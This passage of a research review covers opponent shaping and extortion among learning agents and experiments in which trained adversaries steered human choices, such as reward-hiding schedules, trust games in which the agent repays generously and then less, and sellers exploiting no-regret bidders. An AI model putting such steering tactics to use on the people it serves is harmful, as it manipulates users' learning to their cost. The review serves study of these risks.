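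Cooperation in the mixed groups depended little on the shapers' initial policies. Shapers that began with about a 1% chance of cooperating soon learned to shape the naive learners, and later began cooperating with each other. Shapers that began with tit-for-tat moved away from it because a slightly different policy led naive learners to cooperate sooner. They still cooperated fully with each other.

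Meulemans and colleagues checked whether the shapers had learned something like zero-determinant extortion. They took the policies from 64 training runs and found the closest match to each in a family of such strategies. The trained policies fitted the family well, unlike random policies. But the family includes tit-for-tat, whose extortion factor is 1, so a good fit does not prove extortion. The payoffs are better evidence, because the naive learners cooperated on terms that favoured the shapers.

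The account also explains an odd result with LOLA. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when each looked only a few updates ahead, but earned little when each looked 20 updates ahead. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these far-sighted agents and trained a new naive learner against it, the agent extorted the learner, so it had not become a constant defector. The learner that LOLA simulates behaves much like the real opponent, which is also an extorter, when the look-ahead is short, but after many simulated updates it has already given in to the extortion, and the calculation no longer includes an opponent that resists. Performance improved when the researchers added back an ordinary gradient against the opponent's current policy.

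### A policy gradient that takes learning into account

Exact returns can be computed only in very small games. For larger ones, Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient called COALA-PG, which needs only sampled play. The naive learner plays B games in parallel and updates its policy after each batch. The shaper remembers earlier batches and updates its weights only after a series of them, as in the Shaper algorithm.

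An ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it in the same game. COALA-PG uses

(1/B) × (the rest of this episode's return in the same game + the return from all later episodes in all B games).

The later returns from every game count because the naive learner pools the whole batch into one update, so an action in one game affects how it will play in all of them.

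The equivalent gradient for M-FOS leaves out the factor of 1/B for the current episode. With 16 parallel games, this gives immediate reward 16 times too much weight compared with the effect on the learner. Groups trained with this gradient ended up defecting. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS agents had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but those agents learned from exact returns.

In the main test of COALA-PG, each naive learner went through 20 episodes of ten rounds. Three quarters of the shapers' partners were naive learners and the rest were other shapers, and no shaper was told which kind it was facing. The shapers cooperated with each other, but not when the researchers removed the naive learners. Shapers trained only against naive learners first got them to defect less, then exploited them towards the end of the run.

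Meulemans and colleagues also used a small grid game called CleanUp-lite. Apples grow in one column and dirt collects in another. No apples grow while three or more cells are dirty, and the game starts with three dirty cells, so somebody has to clean. Each player can use a beam to freeze the other for five steps. Shapers got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to use the beam less. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods, because there were more apples. When shapers trained in a mixed group played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained by the other methods did.

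### Extortion and cooperation without a shaping algorithm

COALA-PG is still an algorithm built for shaping, and it requires some agents to be naive learners and others to be shapers. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a shaping algorithm nor this division of roles. Its agents are recurrent networks that remember the whole game, so they can adapt by in-context learning. Each game is a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with the same payoffs as above. An agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed partners, whose five probabilities of cooperating are random. It is not told which kind of partner it has.

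Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. A2C is a standard policy-gradient method, so it updates its weights as a naive learner does. In Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), a network learns to predict the moves and rewards in a game. The agent uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, favours moves with better predicted returns, and then retrains the network on the games it has played. Neither method differentiates through a partner's update or adds a reward for influence, and no agent has a longer horizon than the others.

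With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then made two changes, one at a time, and each of them led to mutual defection:

- They told the agent at the start of each game which fixed policy it was facing, or that it was facing another learning agent.
- They removed the fixed partners, so that the agents trained only against each other.

The results cover ten training runs.

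Both changes remove the need to work out who the partner is. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate policy for that case, and the two then play like naive learners, which usually ends in mutual defection. An agent that does not know has to base its play on its partner's early moves, so the partner can gain by choosing those moves to influence it.

The two changes alone do not establish this explanation. Some of the random fixed partners reward cooperation, so an agent that cannot yet tell whom it is facing may have reason to cooperate for a while anyway. Weis and colleagues therefore also tested the mechanism one stage at a time.

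Researchers first trained an agent only against fixed partners. It learned to identify each partner's policy during the game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent's weights, though it could still adapt through its memory, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first agent by leading it to cooperate on unequal terms.

The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round, more than its partner but less than the 1 it would have earned if both had always cooperated. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, more than mutual cooperation would have given it but less than the Stackelberg value of 1.5. Its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suggest that it had found a complicated strategy against its particular partner.

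In the last stage, two extorters trained against each other. With PPI, each extorter drew more cooperation from the other during the game, and the weight updates reinforced this until both were cooperative. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The agents also had no fixed partners at this stage, which the earlier results suggest they need.

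Nobody designed these agents to shape their partners. An agent that maximises its return from one game normally gains nothing from how its partner's weights change afterwards. But if the partner adapts during the game, the benefits of steering it arrive before the game ends and count towards the agent's return. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then produce extortion, for the same reason that a longer horizon was enough for M-FOS to learn shaping.

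The frozen agent's weights were a fixed rule that gave a move for every possible history, and the extorter found a good response to that rule, much as LILI did with its hand-written partners. Unlike those partners' rules, this one came from training to reply well to unfamiliar partners, so it acts as a learning algorithm within a game even though the weights don't change. Limiting the frozen agent's memory would show how much of the extorter's reward depended on the frozen agent's adaptation. Each extorter also trained against one particular frozen agent, so it might not be able to extort a different one.

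### When one side stops adapting

These results support the view that mutual vulnerability to extortion stabilises cooperation. An agent that adapts can be extorted, but an extorter leaves its partner a reason to cooperate, so two agents that both keep learning tend to move away from defection and one-sided exploitation. Agents using different algorithms can also learn to cooperate. COALA-PG agents trained against M-FOS agents got them to cooperate, although M-FOS agents in the same experiments defected when trained only with each other.

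The opposing view is that cooperation lasts only while the two sides are evenly matched. In most of these experiments, the agents that ended up cooperating had the same payoffs, the same kind of network and the same training. Freezing one agent removes part of this symmetry, and three experiments did so with different results:

| Frozen agent | Result when a new learner trains against it |
|---|---|
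| In-context learner trained on fixed partners (Weis and colleagues) | The new learner extorts the frozen agent |
| LOLA agent that looks 20 updates ahead (Meulemans and colleagues) | The frozen agent extorts the new learner |
| Language model trained with Advantage Alignment (Piche and colleagues) | The new learner learns to cooperate |

The outcome depends on the policy the agent had when its weights were frozen. The in-context learner had trained only against partners that could not learn. Punishing them gained it nothing, so it had no reason to learn to do it and was easy to steer. The Advantage Alignment agent had learned to retaliate against greedy partners, so it stayed safe without further training. The far-sighted LOLA agent benefited from being frozen because it could no longer learn to give in.

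An agent that stops learning while it is cooperative is in the weakest position, because a shaper like that of Khan and colleagues can defect against it.

### Unequal speed, skill and stakes

The evidence mostly suggests that the agent that updates less often has the advantage. Meulemans and colleagues' naive learners update after every episode, while the shapers that extort them wait until the end of the series. The shaper in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* also updated less often than the model it exploited. But in both cases the slower agent also had a longer horizon, so its slower updates may not explain its success. Weis and colleagues' learning agents all adapt quickly through memory and slowly through their weights, so their results do not show whether cooperation would survive if one agent's weights changed much faster than the other's.

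Unequal skill can also end cooperation, but not reliably. M-FOS exploited LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma with only one of its two training methods. In Chicken, the agent that committed first won.

Unequal stakes are a more basic problem, because mutual pressure works only if each player has something the other wants enough. Suppose each player still loses 1 point by cooperating, but the stronger player's cooperation gives the weaker player 2 points, while the weaker player's gives the stronger player only 1.2. The stronger player then has to reciprocate just over half of the weaker player's cooperation to make it worthwhile for the weaker player. The weaker player has to reciprocate more than five sixths of the stronger player's, so it has much less room to demand a better deal. If the weaker player's cooperation gave only 0.8 points, even full reciprocation would not make up for the point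 the stronger player loses by cooperating. The stronger player would do best to defect, and the weaker player would then have no reason to cooperate either.

Neither Weis and colleagues nor Meulemans and colleagues tested a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) mentions other work on unequal incentives, in which agents have an internal motive for fairness, adjusted for the differences between them. This motive changes the agents' objectives, so that work does not show that self-interested agents would cooperate under the same conditions.

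Self-interested learners may also be able to reach cooperation without mutual extortion. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which reinforcement learners cooperate because they value the future more than a short-term temptation. Valuing the future is not always enough, though, since Foerster and colleagues' naive learners valued it and still ended up defecting.

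### More than two players

Souly and colleagues also varied the number of Shaper agents in groups of three to five players. The results depended on how many players had to cooperate for the group to do well.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the group's total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When shapers were the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell. This result partly fits the idea that mixed groups do best, but the shapers did not push each other into full cooperation.

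In Snowdrift, everyone benefits if at least one player clears the snow. Adding shapers raised the total reward by making it easier to get a naive learner to clear the snow. Extra shapers generally did not help in the stag hunt or a version of the tragedy of the commons, which reward cooperation only if enough players join in. The exception was a three-player game where one shaper cooperated and let the other defect.

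The training method probably made coordination easier, because shapers played only with other shapers in their own group, and the next generation came from the most successful groups. Shapers trained independently would have less opportunity to adjust to each other.

Larger groups can cooperate if their designers build in reciprocity. In Commons Harvest, a group of seven Advantage Alignment agents preserved the apple bushes. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to any number of agents by adding a separate shaping term for each partner. But every term uses the same record of the agent's own past advantages, regardless of who caused them, so after the agent has done well, the formula reinforces actions that help a free-rider just as much as actions that help a partner who contributed.

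## Experiments in which people are the learners

An agent meant to steer people as they learn has to practise on a simulation of them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a simulation from records of human choices, trained an agent against it, and then tried the agent on new people. This is the most direct test of whether steering learned in simulation works on people.

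### Building a simulated person

The substitute is a recurrent network that imitates people doing a simple task. At each step it takes in the person's last action, the reward that followed and what is now on the screen, and it outputs a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts its weights until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had proposed such networks in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) because the usual models of human learning make specific assumptions that may not fit how people behave. The networks had only 3 to 10 memory units, depending on the task. Larger ones might have made worse predictions in situations that the recorded data did not cover.

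Next, the researchers froze the network's weights and trained a second agent, the adversary, to control it. The frozen network could still adapt through its memory, as people do within a session, so the adversary faced an in-context learner. The adversary could read that memory and chose the next reward or stimulus. It earned a reward whenever the network produced the target behaviour, and it learned to maximise its total reward over a whole session, much as M-FOS does over a series of episodes.

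In the final stage, a real person made the choices. The network used those choices to update its memory, which gave the adversary a running estimate of what the person had learned. The adversary did not train further.

| Task | Length | People whose choices trained the network | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 100 choices | 484 | 157 |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 350 trials | 770 | 139 |
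| Investing with a partner | 10 rounds | 232 | 209 and 155, with two different adversaries |

The test participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs. Each received $0.40, plus a cent for each reward in the first task or each unit of money in the third.

### Steering choices with a fixed supply of rewards

In the first task, a person repeatedly chooses the left or right square and sees a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for none. The adversary's goal is to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it sets whether each square would give a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it cannot simply assign more rewards to the target.

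The adversary can, however, control which rewards the person finds. Suppose someone chooses the other square 20% of the time. If that square's 25 rewards were placed at random, the person would find about five of them. If the adversary instead placed them when the chance of that choice was only 5%, the person would find one or two.

Dezfouli and colleagues saw this tactic in simulations. The adversary first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards without the person noticing, and rewarded the target only occasionally to save rewards for later. If the person switched away from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded it more often. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square once without reward. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other square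 just after they left it.

The 157 human participants chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% for the simulated person. Measured from an even split, the adversary's effect on people was about three quarters as large as its effect in simulation.

The effect depended on practising against the right kind of learner. For comparison, Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a network that imitated Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and usually picks the higher one. The table shows how often each adversary got its opponent to choose the target:

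| Adversary's practice opponent | Network imitating Q-learning | Network imitating people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network imitating Q-learning** | 73.8% | 58.1% | not tested |
| **Network imitating people** | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage when it met the other kind of learner. Few of the shapers in earlier sections faced such a mismatch.

The first task is good evidence of steering. The adversary could affect people only through rewards, so somebody whose choices did not depend on past rewards could not have been steered. The experiment covered a single session of 100 choices and did not test whether the preference lasted. It also had no comparison group with randomly placed rewards, so a natural preference for the target's side could account for a little of the 70%.

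### Two less clear cases of steering

The second task tested self-control. Participants had to press the space bar in 90% of trials and hold back in the other 10%, when a different shape appeared. The adversary chose when the 10% came. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

This adversary received no information about how a particular person was responding. It put more of the rare trials towards the end, when people in the original data were more likely to press by mistake. Its sequence of trials may have increased these mistakes by helping to build a habit of pressing. But people would also make more mistakes late in a session if they were tired, so the result could reflect a predictable weakness that the adversary did not create. Dezfouli and colleagues also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so the figures describe the more careful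 participants.

The third task was a trust game. In each round, the person receives 20 units and may invest some of them with the adversary. The investment triples, and the adversary returns 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled sum. If the person invested 10 units and got back a third of the resulting 30, both would end the round with 20. A person who never invests keeps 200 units over the ten rounds, worth $2.

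One adversary learned to maximise its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, then much less, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more from people than a partner that repaid at random did. But a random partner returns half the money on average, so part of that advantage came from repaying less. A partner that always repaid little would have been a better comparison.

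A second adversary learned to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It repaid more, and people invested more as the game went on. The final gap in earnings was smaller than with the random or the selfish partner. The same training method therefore produced exploitation or fairness depending only on what the adversary was rewarded for.

It is less certain that either adversary changed how people played. In the data from the random partner, people generally invested more after a larger repayment. They may have started with this rule and kept it throughout, as a fixed strategy like tit-for-tat does. An adversary could then do well by finding the best response to the rule. The selfish adversary's early generosity does look like a way to build trust for later rounds, but with only ten rounds it is hard to tell whether the adversary changed people's rule or just exploited it.

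### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of learning are better than psychological intuition at influencing choices. Entrants designed ways of placing the 25 rewards on each side over 100 choices, and the design that drew people most strongly to the target would win. Entrants in the fixed track submitted a complete schedule in advance, while those in the reactive track submitted a program that could respond to each person's earlier choices.

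There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to test on people, so a designer who relies on a model has to search for one that works well in simulation. Dan and Loewenstein showed how this might go with a simulated Q-learner:

| How the rewards were placed | Fixed schedule | Reactive program |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the other side's last | 55% | not tested |
| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
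| Optimised for CATIE, a different model of learning | 53% | 52% |

CATIE is a psychological model that combines several tendencies, including following recent trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring. A schedule designed for it did worse against the Q-learner than the simple intuitive schedule, which again shows how much a designer depends on an accurate model of the learner.

The ranking was different when the learners were people. *Beyond intuition* (Technion UK, 2025) reports that a schedule based on CATIE did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. But in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report that their own entry, which used no mathematical model of learning, beat all the others in both tracks. Both accounts can be true if the first covers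 only the fixed track, as an earlier report by the organisers did.

The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom met a single entry. Two slightly different versions of the winning program, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), took the top places:

| Entry | Choices of the target |
|---|---|
| RaCaS, better version | 70.4% |
| RaCaS, other version | 69.2% |
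| Best fixed schedule | about 65%, calculated from the published differences |

The difference between the two RaCaS versions could easily be due to chance, but both clearly outperformed the best fixed schedule. Together they averaged 69.8% over 262 people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of 1.16, meaning that the average shift from an even split was 1.16 times the standard deviation between people. That standard deviation was therefore about 17 percentage points, so a typical participant favoured the target, but some hardly did.

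### A pattern that people follow

RaCaS follows hand-written rules. Early in the session, the target gives a reward on every second consecutive choice. Later it does so on every third, then every fourth and every fifth, before rewards become more frequent again towards the end. If a person tries the other side, the pattern stops until they have gone back to the target. RaCaS places most of the other side's rewards on trials where the target is also due to give one, when the person is unlikely to switch, and leaves any others for the end.

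Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that the regularity itself attracted people, because people like to discover and confirm a pattern and dislike breaking it. A simpler possibility is that people learned only from rewards, with no interest in patterns. About three quarters of the rewards they found came from the target, and attempts on the other side were rewarded less often. That made the other side look worse, so people tried it less, which let the program hide even more of that side's rewards.

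Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the appeal of a predictable pattern from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. A direct test would compare RaCaS with a program that also hid the other side's rewards and rewarded people at the same average rate, but at irregular intervals. Whatever the explanation, people's choices depended on what they had experienced during the session, so the result is evidence of steering.

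RaCaS did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary, scoring 69.8% to the adversary's 70%. The two were tested separately, on different participants, but under the same task rules. The comparison provides no evidence that reinforcement learning found a better way to steer people than a few hand-written rules. In *Behind RaCaS*, the designers call the program a first step and expect that tuning its settings would improve it.

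Participants lost very little by following the pattern. Anyone who tossed a coin for every choice would find 25 of the 50 rewards on average, however the program placed them. A program could also limit anyone to 25 by always putting the two sides' rewards on the same trials. A participant's security level is therefore 25 rewards. People who played against RaCaS found just over 25 on average. It took away most of what a good player could have gained, but did not push the average below what tossing a coin would have earned. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards and the rest 24.6, a difference worth about 3 cents.

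A no-regret guarantee would not protect people here. Always choosing the same square earns exactly 25, whichever square it is, so a person can choose the target in every round without regret in the technical sense. The designer gains from the choices themselves and does not need to reduce the person's earnings.

### Learning things one knows to be irrelevant

Some errors in human learning persist even when people know the rules of the task. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, asked people to choose between coloured options and told them that only colour affected the chance of a reward. The options' positions on the screen were random. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

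People learned from the positions anyway. After a reward, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the same side, even when the next choice offered two completely different colours. In another experiment, the habit persisted over three days of practice, and people with a stronger habit were less accurate and earned smaller bonuses. It also appeared when position mattered and colour did not. The effect was stronger in people with lower working memory capacity.

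These experiments show a fault that an adversary could exploit if it controlled where options appeared on the screen, although no adversary took part in them. Explaining the rules may not be enough to protect people, because Ben-Artzi and colleagues' participants understood the rules and still made the mistake.

### Extortion by a computer program

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the experiments with hidden rewards, people can defect to punish whoever is steering them. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each against a fixed program. The students knew neither the length of the game nor that their opponent was a computer. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, reports that each player earned €0.30 if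 both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.50 and the cooperator nothing. These payoffs follow the 5/3/1/0 scale at 10 cents a point.

Two of the programs were zero-determinant extorters. The strong one had an extortion factor of 3, like Press and Dyson's example, and the mild one had a factor of 1.5. The other two were generous. They linked the payoffs in a similar way but never earned more than their partners on average over a long game, and they sometimes cooperated after a partner had defected. A player who cared only about money had a reason to cooperate in every round against all four.

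| Program | Average against the students | Long-run average against full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong extortion** | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| **Mild extortion** | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| **Mild generosity** | 2.35 | 3.00 |
| **Strong generosity** | 2.37 | 3.00 |

Both extorters earned more than the students they played, which follows mathematically from their strategies. But they earned less than the generous programs, because the students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extorters and 68% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

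Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' reduced cooperation as punishment. Students who cooperated 10 percentage points less against the strong extorter lowered its earnings by €0.029 per round and their own by €0.011. Over half the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. A naive learner would have no such motive and would eventually give in, as the one in Press and Dyson's simulations did.

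However, habit could account for much of the difference. Across all four groups, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Over a long game, a player who simply followed these two percentages, with no sense of fairness and no learning, would cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extorters and 63% against the generous programs, averaged over the same groups. That difference is three quarters of the gap that Hilbe and colleagues found. It arises because the extorters never cooperate after the other player defects, so the two can get stuck in mutual defection, whereas the generous programs make it possible to return to cooperation.

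The calculation uses percentages pooled over all four groups, so it may hide real differences in how people treated the programs. It also does not explain how behaviour changed over time. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, which suggests that people learned. Cooperation with extorters rose only from 30% to 40%, which could have been due to chance.

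The stakes were higher than in the tasks on Mechanical Turk. The experiment took about an hour. Students earned an average of €7.65 against the strong extorter and €16.78 against the strongly generous program, on top of a €10 fee.

### Telling people that the opponent is a machine

Two explanations for the extorters' poor results are that the students resented unfair treatment by what might have been a person, and that 60 rounds were too few to learn that cooperation paid. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested both. It used the strong extorter and the strongly generous program with 256 students, some of whom knew that they were playing a computer. There were eight groups of 32, one for each combination of program, length and information. These were the results:

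| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students not told** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| **Students told** | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long games where students knew the truth, the extorter averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. In half of its games, the extorter scored more than the 3 points per round that constant mutual cooperation would have given it. Students cooperated with it in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Its average rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

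This is the closest that people came to behaving like the naive learner in Press and Dyson's simulations. The program never changed, so its earnings rose because of what the students did. They had probably learned that they earned more by cooperating. But this took hundreds of rounds, and the extorter still earned well below the 3.73 it would have earned if the students had always cooperated.

Students who knew they were playing against a machine were more likely to cooperate after the extorting program had just defected, perhaps because the defection seemed less like an insult. Without that knowledge, a long game did not help the extorter, since people kept refusing to cooperate and so had little chance to learn what cooperation would earn them. In this game, telling people they were dealing with a machine made them easier to exploit rather than protecting them, although it would also help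 a rational player stop a pointless protest against a program that cannot change.

### When the extorter is also a person

People can stop extorting others if it does not benefit them, so experiments between people show whether refusing to give in deters extortion. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people do try to extort each other. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

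Refusing to cooperate with extorters does not necessarily change their behaviour. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played 49 rounds, and in some groups a player could win a €10 bonus for being competitive. The extorters' partners often defected, although they would have earned more by cooperating fully. The extorters did not become more cooperative between the first 30 rounds and the last 19. They earned less from the game than generous players did and came out ahead only because of the bonus. Their partners failed to steer them, probably because the bonus was worth more than what the partners could withhold.

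Unequal power can make extortion profitable without a bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group had a stronger position than the others, and in one version of the game that player could replace a partner. In that version, 13 of the 29 powerful players became extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for powerful players who did not extort. Their partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, yet cooperated in 59% of rounds, compared with 37% for the extorters. A partner who can be replaced has more to lose by refusing, so the threat of replacement may explain this result as much as learning does.

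### Influencing people who share the agent's goal

Most of the programs described so far were rewarded for getting people to do things that did not benefit those people. Robots and assistants more often have to influence a partner who wants the same outcome they are designed to achieve.

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on recordings of people playing together. Offline reinforcement learning works out a policy from recorded behaviour alone, so training needs neither a simulated person nor experiments on real people. It can combine useful parts of different recordings into a strategy that none of the recorded players used. In Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and serve food in a shared kitchen, the agent improved the performance of its human partners. The partners could have improved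 because the agent prompted better moves or because it changed what they had learned.

Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, directly modelled how people learn to operate a robot arm by remote control. An operator starts with an imperfect idea of how the arm moves, perhaps underestimating its inertia, and corrects that idea with experience. The researchers used recorded behaviour to estimate how people revise such ideas after each new observation. The robot could then choose its movements partly for what they would teach the operator. In a study with a real robot arm, this form of opponent shaping helped participants become better operators.

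Language models have also played repeated games with people. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored better and coordinated with people more successfully when instructed to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to influence its partners, and predicting someone's next move does not require any idea of how that person is learning.

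## What follows for populations of humans and machines

Three conditions must hold for a deployed system to gain reward by steering how others learn. It must deal with the same people or programs repeatedly, so that it can benefit after they have changed. Its training must count reward over a period long enough for them to adapt. It also needs enough experience to find a plan that increases its reward, either from live contact or from a simulator accurate enough for the plan to work outside it.

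M-FOS had all three because its designers supplied them. Real systems meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Setting | Repeated contact | Does the reward cover the others' adaptation? | Source of experience | Evidence of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | The same bidders return many times | Yes, if the seller maximises long-run revenue | Records of bids | Theory |
| Recommender systems | The same people use them daily | Only if long-term engagement counts | Records of clicks, simulated users | Simulation |
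| Assistants trained on users' ratings | Some users return often | Rarely beyond one conversation | Ratings from real or simulated users | Simulation, with users that mostly do not change |
| Incentives for groups | The same group plays many rounds | Yes, by design | Simulated players | Small experiments with people |

### Selling to a bidder that learns

Advertisers on search engines bid for the same keywords repeatedly, often through software. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) cite measurements from Bing in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning, and work out how much a seller could earn from such a bidder.

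In a version of their example with 1,200 rounds, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. These values come up at random and only the buyer sees them. The best fixed price earns the seller 300 on average, while the items are worth 600 to the buyer in total.

The seller instead offers a choice between bidding 1 and staying out. A bid of 1 gets the item free in the first 600 rounds and costs 1 in the last 600. The buyer uses a mean-based rule with a separate record for each value, showing what a bid of 1 would have earned if the item had always had that value:

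| Value of the item | Record of bidding 1 after round 600 | Change per round afterwards | Buyer stops bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 150 | −0.75 | After round 800 |
| 0.5 | 300 | −0.5 | After round 1,200 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Never |

The buyer pays 1 in every round from 601 to 800, then in about half of the remaining 400 rounds, so the seller earns 400. When the item is worth 0.5, the buyer keeps paying twice what it is worth until the end. The buyer still has no regret in the technical sense, because staying out would also have earned it 0.

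The seller can earn almost the full 600 by adding more possible bids and timing their free and expensive periods. The schedule doesn't depend on how likely each value is. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

The trick depends on buyers bidding more than the item is worth to them. If they never overbid, the seller in the example can still earn 350. The best plan against buyers who never overbid is an auction in which the winner pays its own bid and the minimum price falls over time. This looks like an ordinary auction, so a bidder might not notice anything unusual.

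Braverman and colleagues constructed a better learning rule that removes the seller's advantage. It also compares the buyer's results with those it would have had by playing as if the item were worth less. In the example, a buyer with a value of 0.5 would regret not having stopped after round 800, as it did when the value was 0.25. Against this rule, the seller can earn no more than it would from the best fixed price, apart from an amount that becomes negligible in a long game.

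A rival bidder can also steer a learner. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies two-bidder auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. A rival can get no more than its Stackelberg value from a mean-based learner whose value for the item is fixed and public, but it can sometimes get much more if that value is private and varies at random. Low polytope swap regret, the condition mentioned earlier for games with private information, prevents this.

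These theorems cover sellers and bidders who already know what kind of rule they face. They don't show that a seller trained on revenue would discover the plan. In the example, the seller would have to give away 600 items before earning anything.

### Pricing at different speeds

Sellers that adjust their prices in response to each other can influence one another in the same way. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 units minus three times its own price plus twice its rival's price. If each keeps choosing the most profitable price given its rival's current price, they settle at a price of 2.50 and earn 18.75 each.

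Now suppose one seller replies almost instantly, while the other changes its price slowly and maximises its long-run profit. The slow seller raises its price to about 2.86 because it can count on the fast one to follow, and the fast one moves to 2.62. The slow seller earns 19.05 and the fast one 20.58. Both gain at their customers' expense, and here the follower gains more than the leader. The slow seller has to take its rival's response into account, because slowness alone would not have this effect. This calculation shows what could happen in an invented market, not how often real pricing software behaves this way.

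Prices can also move away from the competitive level without either side planning it. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine learning for designing economic rules, describes simulated repeated auctions in which the bidders used deep Q-learning. The bidders colluded more often when the winner paid its own bid than when it paid the second-highest bid. In the first kind of auction, a bidder only has to beat the others by a small step, which makes it easier for bidders to return to low bids after one of them experiments. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made these auctions more competitive. The collusion shows that learners can together harm a third party, but it doesn't show that any of them was steering another.

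### Recommenders that change their audience

A recommender system can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. The change can be welcome, as when a collision warning leads to fewer collisions. It is a problem when the system changes its users and the designers only wanted better predictions.

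Designers often try to avoid this by rewarding a system only for immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tested whether that works in a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that counts only immediate reward should therefore defect, and simple policy-gradient agents did.

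The outcome changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had been cooperating had higher rewards at each comparison, so they were kept and copied. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, but selection favoured those whose actions raised later rewards. Testing several versions of a recommender and keeping the one with the best monthly figures may have the same effect.

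Even without selection, a short horizon sometimes failed to stop an agent cooperating. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that ignored future reward kept cooperating in 80% to 90% of rounds. Most of its cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves, and most of its defections followed defections, so it partly credited each action with the effect of the previous action.

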